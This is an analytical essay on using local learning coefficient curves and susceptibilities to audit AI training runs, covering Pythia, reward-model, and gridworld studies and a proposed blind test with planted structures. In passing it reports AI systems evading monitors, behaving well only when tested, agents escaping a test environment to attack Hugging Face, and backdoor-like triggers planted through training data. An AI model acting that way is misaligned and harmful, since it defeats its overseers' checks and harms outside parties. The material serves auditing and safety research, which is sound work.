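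The estimates for single components did more than rise as the loss fell. Over training, they followed the probe for the distance to the last unmatched bracket (partial correlation 0.46), and none of the local measurements did. They gave almost no information about timing, because they didn't follow the probe's changes from one checkpoint to the next (0.02). They also followed the quartic coefficient (0.50) but not the Fisher trace, because the quartic term matters more when the weights vary over a larger range. In the landscape w²/2 + w⁴/10, the quartic term adds less than 1% to the average loss if w varies by about 0.1, but it is more than five times as large as the quadratic term if w varies by about 3. B itself mostly follows a trend shared by the whole model and has a slightly negative relation to a component's causal role.

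A smooth, repeatable curve in earlier estimates for large models therefore isn't enough to show that the sampler measured the intended landscape. The curve may still carry information, but researchers have to find out what it measures by calibration, because the theory of the LLC applies only near the trained weights. With every estimate, they could easily report the distance travelled relative to the size of the weights and the loss at the sampled points. The same check would be worthwhile in small models, since the settings for the two-layer language model, with γ = 100, also allow a spread of about 0.1 per weight, and whether that is far depends on the size of its weights.

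The finding is limited to short chains of plain SGLD on a narrow task. Samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter could behave differently, and the largest set of LLC estimates so far used such a sampler.

### LLC estimates up to 6.9 billion parameters

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, 2025) estimated whole-model LLCs at many checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to test whether models with higher LLCs are harder to compress. Their main compression method was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats.

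The expected link comes from the definition of the LLC as a volume exponent. If the region of good parameters is small, a coarse grid will probably have no point inside it, so the weights need more precision. For a tolerance ε and d parameters, Urdshals and colleagues derive, by an informal argument,

bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

They found a close linear relationship between the estimated LLC and compressibility over a large range of checkpoints, with R² = 0.98 for the models in their main comparison. They excluded checkpoints outside that range from the fits.

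They present this as an independent check on LLC estimation in models whose true LLC is unknown. It is good evidence that the estimates aren't arbitrary, since quantization doesn't involve a sampler. But both quantities rose throughout training, and two curves that rise together can fit a line well without sharing a cause. In the Pythia-1B study, most of the agreement between geometry and ablation came from a common trend. Comparing changes between neighbouring checkpoints would be a stricter test.

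The straight line is also more an empirical finding than a confirmation of the formula. With ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and λ can't exceed d/2, so the formula gives at most half a bit per parameter. Rounding each parameter to even three values takes more than that, so at this tolerance most of the bits must come from the constants that the formula leaves out.

An increase of 0.5 nats is well outside the region that Ji and colleagues use, where the loss can change by at most 0.1. So compressibility may agree with the LLC estimates partly because both measure how much large changes degrade a model. The two studies would then be compatible, but the agreement with compressibility wouldn't show that the estimates are local. Urdshals and colleagues name the sensitivity to sampler settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values as their main limitations.

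They didn't divide the curves into stages or look for circuits, and they report no unknown structure.

### Susceptibilities in a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) measured susceptibilities in a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that they had trained as a reward model. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, and Wang et al. wanted to reduce this bias by changing the weight of each training pair.

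Earlier susceptibility studies examined how a change in the data would affect each attention head. Wang and colleagues instead estimated how giving more weight to a training pair would affect the loss on three parts of a benchmark. In the easy part the better answer is also longer or more formatted, in the normal part the two answers match in style, and in the hard part the worse answer has the more elaborate style. From these estimates they computed a weight for each of 74,508 pairs, intended to raise the loss on the easy part and lower it on the hard part, and then retrained the model. They did not estimate an LLC.

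Accuracy on the hard part rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds, but fell by about the same amount on the easy part, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The same weights also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, without new susceptibility measurements. A simpler scheme that weighted pairs only by length overshot the target and did much more damage on a second benchmark, which suggests that the susceptibilities captured more than length. Retraining is a strong test because its result doesn't depend on what the sampler is supposed to have measured. But the researchers chose the target and strength of the intervention by comparing benchmark results for several options, so the theory alone didn't predict the outcome.

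The bias was already known, but a side effect was unexpected. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the easy part of the safety questions that the model should answer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the new weights had penalised pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal, because the better answer is much longer. They searched the training data for such pairs, found that these accounted for much of the drop, and confirmed this with an ablation.

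| | Ji and colleagues | Urdshals and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model measured | 1 billion parameters | 6.9 billion | 9 billion |
| Quantity | Curvature and LLC estimates for components | Whole-model LLC | Susceptibilities of benchmark losses |
| Timing | Mostly a trend shared by the whole model | A rise over training, no stages marked | None, one finished model |
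| Location | Weak, except for the gain Fisher | None | Training pairs, not components |
| Identification | None from the geometry | None | A type of training pair |
| Known beforehand? | The circuit was, by design | No structure studied | The bias was, the side effect was not |
| Visible in the total loss? | Not tested for the circuit | Not tested | The benchmark showed the side effect |
| Intervention | Ablation, no retraining | None on a structure | Retraining with new weights |

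The side effect is the only surprise in these three studies that the researchers then explained. However, they found it through a benchmark score, and their explanation began with a hypothesis about length. They used the susceptibilities to connect that hypothesis to particular training pairs, which is valuable for fixing a model but did not show that anything had formed inside it or when.

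## Using stage detection to audit a training run

An outside auditor may have to judge whether a model picked up anything dangerous during training, with no particular danger in mind. Computing an LLC curve requires more access than testing the finished model, which only requires a way to send it prompts. The auditor needs the weights at many closely spaced checkpoints and must be able to compute gradients at each one, because the sampler uses those gradients.

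Auditors also need samples of the data that the developer actually used. A few training examples might teach a coding model to insert a security flaw whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. If the phrase never appears in the auditors' sample, changing the parameters behind this behaviour doesn't change the measured loss, so those parameters add nothing to the LLC estimate. Auditors also need the learning-rate schedule and a log of changes to the data, since either can change the shape of the LLC curve.

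Storing all this is easy for a small model. At two bytes per parameter, a billion-parameter model takes up 2 gigabytes. To restart training from a checkpoint, the auditor also needs the optimizer state, the running averages that the training program keeps for every parameter, which typically brings the total to about 14 gigabytes. A thousand such checkpoints take up 14 terabytes. For a trillion-parameter model, they would take up 14 petabytes, which makes the 2023 reply that storage is cheap less convincing.

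### What developers and evaluators do in 2026

Most evaluation still happens from the outside. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that evaluators typically give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is hard to make the results informative beyond the settings tested.

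After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit METR (2026) pointed out that a model may simply get better at evading its monitors as training continues. METR considers this impossible to rule out with traditional tests before release, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* similarly argues for giving outside evaluators access to a model's internals, since a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test.

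Developers have started paying more attention to training itself, especially since July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.) OpenAI's long-term aim is for this documentation to become a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk like those used in aviation.

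The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main practices, including reviewing the training data, penalising models that exploit flaws in their tasks, tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and using checkpoints from the run to attack the developer's own containment. The Chinese-language summary *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜 adds that auditors should get enough access to verify a safety case, and that any senior leader who reviews it can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers are supposed to use targeted ablation or resampling experiments to trace the cause in the training dynamics.

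Investigators can find when a known behaviour first appeared without a stage detector. They can test the middle checkpoint for it, then the middle of whichever half contains its first appearance, and so on. Ten tests are enough to search a thousand checkpoints, as long as the behaviour persists once it has appeared. Stage detection would be worth using only for behaviours nobody has thought to test.

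OpenAI's live monitoring is meant to catch a harmful action within minutes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token it generates and flag concerns for automated investigators, using an estimated 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates during training how reliably its monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. An LLC curve might instead reveal a change in the parameters before the model acted on it.

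Outside evaluators are also getting closer to the training process. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has given the six researchers roughly the same access as its own employees. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may ask it to remove certain details, including those about a model's architecture, which could affect a report that names the layers in which something formed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that such evaluators could observe training, but nobody has settled the standards for their access, reporting and funding.

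On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can get checkpoints, source code and training data, which are most of what they would need to compute an LLC curve. Apollo Research will examine, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will work mainly on monitoring and debugging training runs, so its assessment is the most natural place to try a stage detector.

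Neither The Indian Express nor 卜 mentions the LLC or any other measure of loss geometry among OpenAI's practices. The monitoring that Help Net Security describes relies on activations, reasoning and tool use. Developers publish only part of what they do, so one may be estimating LLCs privately. The approach is established in research, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, counts developmental interpretability among six research orientations.

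### An audit from start to finish

An auditor could use the following procedure on a model with a billion parameters, trained for 143,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, roughly the setup used for Pythia-1B.

1. **Measure coarsely.** Estimate the whole-model LLC at every checkpoint and plot it next to the loss. Check that the sampler stayed near the trained weights, which it failed to do in Pythia-1B with standard settings.
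2. **Flag a boundary.** Choose the smoothing and the tolerance before seeing the curve. Then discard any boundary that coincides with a scheduled change or disappears under slightly different sampler settings.
3. **Get more checkpoints around it.** Restart training from the last checkpoint before the boundary and save every 100 steps. For this to reproduce the original run, the auditor needs the optimizer state and the original order of the data.
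4. **Locate the change.** Compute refined LLCs for the components, susceptibilities for the tokens, or crosscoder features, but only for the checkpoints near the boundary.
5. **Identify the function.** Read the text on which the flagged components or features matter most, and form a hypothesis about what they compute.
6. **Intervene.** Ablate or patch the components to test the hypothesis at one checkpoint. Then restart training from before the boundary without the suspected data, and see whether the structure still forms.
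7. **Decide.** Continue the run, change the data, or stop.

Restarting for the test in step 6 takes much less computation than retraining from scratch. A branch that covers 5,000 steps around the boundary uses 3.5% of the full run's computation. However, if the model has already learned most of what it needs before the branch starts, removing the data at that point may change nothing.

In step 3, the developer could avoid the rerun by saving dense checkpoints, say every 100 steps for the latest 5,000 steps, and deleting the oldest as new ones are saved. The auditor would then have to spot the boundary within those 5,000 steps. This is difficult because the procedure marks pauses between changes. It can confirm a peak or a plateau only after later checkpoints show what the curve did next, and by then the change before the pause is complete. An alarm based on an unusually steep slope would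 come earlier. Either way, an LLC curve is better suited to deciding whether a run should continue than to preventing a structure from forming.

The strength of the final decision depends on how many of these steps succeeded.

| What the auditor has | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A boundary in the LLC curve | Something changed, possibly only the learning rate or the sampler's behaviour |
| The same boundary under several sampler settings, with no scheduled change nearby | The local loss geometry probably changed around this time |
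| Components or tokens whose measurements change there | Where to look, but not what the change does |
| A function confirmed by ablation or patching | The model uses these components for this function |
| A branch of training without the data, in which the structure no longer forms | The structure depends on these data |
| A flat curve | The measurement detected no large net change on the sampled data |

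Only the fourth and fifth rows would give a reviewer much reason to veto a run on safety grounds. A stage boundary alone justifies further investigation and perhaps a short pause.

### Resolution and cost

With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, an auditor would get only two or three estimates from the 2,000-step stage in which the small language model's LLC falls. If there were three, two would lie on the stage's boundaries.

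Adding checkpoints reduces the effect of noise only slowly. Suppose each LLC estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ, and the auditor fits a straight line through the stage. The estimated change over the stage has a standard deviation of 1.4σ with three evenly spaced points and 0.7σ with 21 points, one every 100 steps, so seven times as many estimates only halve the error. Dense checkpoints are mainly useful for showing when a change starts and whether it is sudden, which three points can't show.

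Even a coarse curve takes much more compute for a larger model. The following table scales up the compute that Hoogland and colleagues used for their small language model. The figures for larger models are rough estimates that assume compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, with the same number of checkpoints, chains and steps.

| Parameters | Full setting | Setting for repeat runs |
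|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 200 GPU hours | 2 accelerator hours |
| 1 billion | 67,000 | 670 |
| 1 trillion | 67 million | 670,000 |

The columns refer to different chips, so their ratio isn't exactly the saving from using fewer chains. With 10,000 accelerators, the computation for a trillion-parameter model would take under three days on the lower curve and about nine months on the higher one. Only the first seems practical for a developer. The table also assumes that the small model's sampler settings work at every size, which the Pythia-1B results give good reason to doubt.

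Locating a change takes more compute than detecting it. The whole-model estimate uses 4,000 sampling steps per checkpoint. Refined LLCs for the 144 components of Pythia-1B, with four chains of 200 steps for each component, would take 115,200 steps per checkpoint, about 29 times as many. Estimating them at only ten checkpoints around one boundary would take about 1.2 million sampling steps, compared with over 16 million for a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps.

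### Missed changes and false alarms

A stage detector can miss a small change, and Hoogland and colleagues expect only fairly large changes to register. It can also miss a change spread over many components that each barely change. Measuring the eight redundant heads in Pythia-1B separately revealed little about the group. Two changes can also cancel out. If a new circuit adds 20 to the LLC while an old one simplifies and subtracts 20, the curve stays flat.

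A false alarm occurs when a curve moves but nothing of concern has formed. Some false alarms reflect real but harmless reorganisation. In Pythia-1B, most of the bracket matching moved from one attention head to another during training, and an auditor could spend weeks establishing that a boundary marked this kind of change. Other false alarms are noise in the estimates, and they become more common when the auditor follows many components at once.

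Pythia-1B has 154 public checkpoints and 144 components, which gives 22,032 changes between neighbouring checkpoints. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, flagging every change of more than three standard deviations would produce about 59 false alarms in a run where nothing happened. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, the auditor would have to raise the threshold to about 4.7 standard deviations, and would then miss more of the smaller real changes. This is another reason to look at components only after the whole-model curve has narrowed down when a change happened.

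A false alarm wastes computation and researchers' time, and too many would lead a developer to ignore the detector, but a missed change could leave a dangerous capability in a model that has passed its audit. An auditor would therefore want a fairly low threshold for investigating further and a much higher one for recommending that a run stop.

A flat LLC curve can't show that a model is safe, even if the estimates are perfect, because models with equal learning coefficients can still differ and rare behaviour barely affects the average loss. A flat stretch also only means that little is changing, so a model that settled on a harmful strategy early in training and kept it could have a flat curve from then on.

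### Capabilities that grow gradually

In 2023, a reader objected that dangerous capabilities may not arrive in jumps. The same reader also pointed out that if training strengthens a subnetwork gradually, it isn't clear when to count it as formed.

Sudden changes are harder to anticipate than gradual ones, which is a reason to prioritize them, but only for abilities that somebody measures. If a model's score on a hacking benchmark rises by one point every 1,000 steps, a developer can extrapolate and decide in advance when to stop. The developer can't do that if the score stays at zero and then jumps to 60. When nobody measures an ability, gradual growth is no easier to foresee than a jump, and a boundary detector is less likely to catch it.

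A capability that added 0.1 to the LLC every 1,000 steps would add about 14 over 143,000 steps. If nothing else changed, this would be easy to detect with estimates that have a standard deviation of 4. But a steady increase creates no stage boundary, and it would blend into the overall rise in the LLC. Comparing checkpoints far apart helps only if the auditor knows how much the LLC would have risen without the capability. Crosscoders are better suited to finding such a capability because they can show individual features building up slowly.

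### Reinforcement learning

Nearly all the evidence about stage detection comes from models that learn to predict data, while OpenAI's guidelines concern reinforcement learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends both the theory and the LLC estimator to that setting.

Elliott and colleagues replace the loss in the definition of the LLC with the regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the reward that the current policy earns. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, here a neural network that outputs a probability for each one. They proved a matching version of the free energy formula for this LLC, so regret trades off against complexity in the same way that loss does.

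The proof requires that no episode (one attempt at the task) can do better than the best average result from the same starting point. This holds if the environment responds to each action in a fixed way and the network can represent an optimal policy. In an environment with chance events, a lucky episode can beat the best average, and Elliott and colleagues think that extending the proof to such environments will take new techniques. As in supervised learning, the theorem covers Bayesian learning. They apply it to ordinary training by analogy and test the analogy by experiment.

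Their test environment is an 11 by 11 grid in which a mouse has to find cheese. The mouse can move up, down, left or right, and earns a larger reward for reaching the cheese sooner. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the others it is in a random cell. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could compute the regret exactly. The agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them.

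Many runs went through three phases.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is | 329 | 85 |

At each transition, the regret fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose sharply, forming the "opposing staircases" that Chen and colleagues saw in the toy autoencoder. The averages come from 25 runs with different random seeds, and the ranges overlap somewhat. If the estimates in each phase were normally distributed, a cut-off of 200 would misclassify about 6% of the estimates from each of the last two phases. The LLC is therefore more useful here for following one run than for identifying the phase of a single checkpoint.

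Elliott and colleagues also trained models in twelve settings, with 14 or 15 seeds each, varying how often the cheese appeared in a random cell and how much a delay reduced the reward. When delays reduced the reward less, the agents took longer to reach phase 2. In two settings they always went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. An auditor therefore can't expect every run to go through all three phases. The researchers chose the setting for their LLC averages because it had the highest share of runs with both transitions, so the clear three-phase pattern is a favourable case.

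This result is good evidence for the theory because the researchers derived the direction of the change in the LLC before checking it. For auditing, it is another calibration, since the transitions were plain in the regret and the researchers did not use the LLC to find the phases. They defined each phase by its behaviour and detected it by measuring how far the policy was from that behaviour.

In every run, the LLC estimate declined gradually during phase 3 while the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network coming to represent the same policy more simply, but they did not look inside the network to check. They suggest estimating refined LLCs for individual layers, which might reveal internal development that isn't visible in the policy.

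Phase 2 illustrates why an auditor can't rely on a plateau. The mouse's regret and LLC both stay steady for a long time, and it behaves perfectly whenever the cheese is in the corner, but it is heading for the corner rather than the cheese. If training had stopped there, as Elliott and colleagues point out, the agent would have had a different goal from the one its designer probably intended. When the cheese is always in the corner during training, an agent never learns to look for it elsewhere. An auditor could discover the agent's actual goal by moving the cheese, but not from the flat curves.

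Applying the estimator to a language model that acts as an agent would be much harder. Changing the parameters changes what the model does, so each sampled version should be judged on episodes that it generates itself. The theory allows researchers to reuse old episodes if they weight each one by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. For a response of 1,000 tokens, this ratio is a product of 1,000 factors. If the new policy makes every token just 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, and if it makes every token 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004, so a few episodes could dominate the estimate. Generating new episodes for every sampling step avoids this problem but requires much more computation.

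### A blind test on checkpoints

None of the studies of LLC curves or susceptibilities discussed so far measures how often these methods find an unknown structure or how often they produce false alarms. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had auditors look for a hidden objective in a finished model without telling them what the objective was. A similar test on checkpoints would also have to withhold when the structure formed and include runs with nothing to find.

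An organiser could train eighty small language models and plant a structure in forty of them. The planted pattern should be one that no standard score measures, such as a rule linking a rare marker to a word much later in the text. To control the timing, the organiser could include the pattern in every run's data from the start but give the tokens that depend on it zero weight in the loss until a secret step. Wang and Murfet's experiments with induction tokens suggest this would work, since giving those tokens zero weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming.

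In the other forty runs, the organiser would make the same switch for randomly chosen tokens that are equally common. Otherwise, analysts might detect the disturbance from the switch itself and get credit for finding a structure. The organiser would also score the planted skill at every checkpoint and record when it reached half its final level. The organiser should measure the delay from that point, because a model may need thousands of steps after the switch to learn the pattern.

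The analysts would fix their settings on separate practice runs, which would also show them the stages that normally occur. For each test run, they would then receive a sample of the data and the checkpoints in order, because an auditor of a live run can't see later checkpoints. They would submit the steps at which they think something unusual happened. Afterwards, they would name the components involved and say what each one computes, so that timing, location and identification get separate scores.

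The hit rate should be compared with chance. If an analyst with LLC estimates flags five steps in a run of 50,000, and a flag counts as a hit when it is within 1,000 steps of the true time, the flags cover up to 20% of the run. Random guessing would therefore succeed up to 20% of the time. A second analyst, who sees only the loss curve, should get the same number of flags per run. The difference between the two analysts' hit rates shows how much the LLC adds.

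The organiser could measure the estimator's errors separately by including a run in which the model never changes. Reordering the attention heads within a layer, along with the matching weights, produces a different weights file for a model that computes exactly the same function. A series of such files would look like a series of checkpoints, and any boundary in its LLC curve would be a false alarm. This is a stricter check than repeating an estimate with another seed, since the analysts wouldn't know that the curve should be flat.

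Forty planted runs are enough for a rough estimate of the hit rate. If the analysts found thirty of the structures, the true rate would probably be between 60% and 86%. With no false alarms in the forty control runs, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 8% of such runs produce one. For a model of 3 million parameters, computing the LLC curves for all eighty runs would take about 160 accelerator hours with the reduced setting, or 16,000 GPU hours with the full one. The organiser could then vary how common the pattern is, how suddenly the model learns it and how many components it involves, to find out which changes the method misses.

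OpenAI has published this kind of figure for its activity monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a useful measurement of delay, but it covers a single incident that OpenAI already knew about, so it can't give a false-alarm rate.

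A good result in small models wouldn't show that the method works in large ones, where the sampler is less reliable. But if the LLC analysts found no more planted structures than the analyst with the loss curve, auditors would have little reason to run the extra computation on a frontier model.
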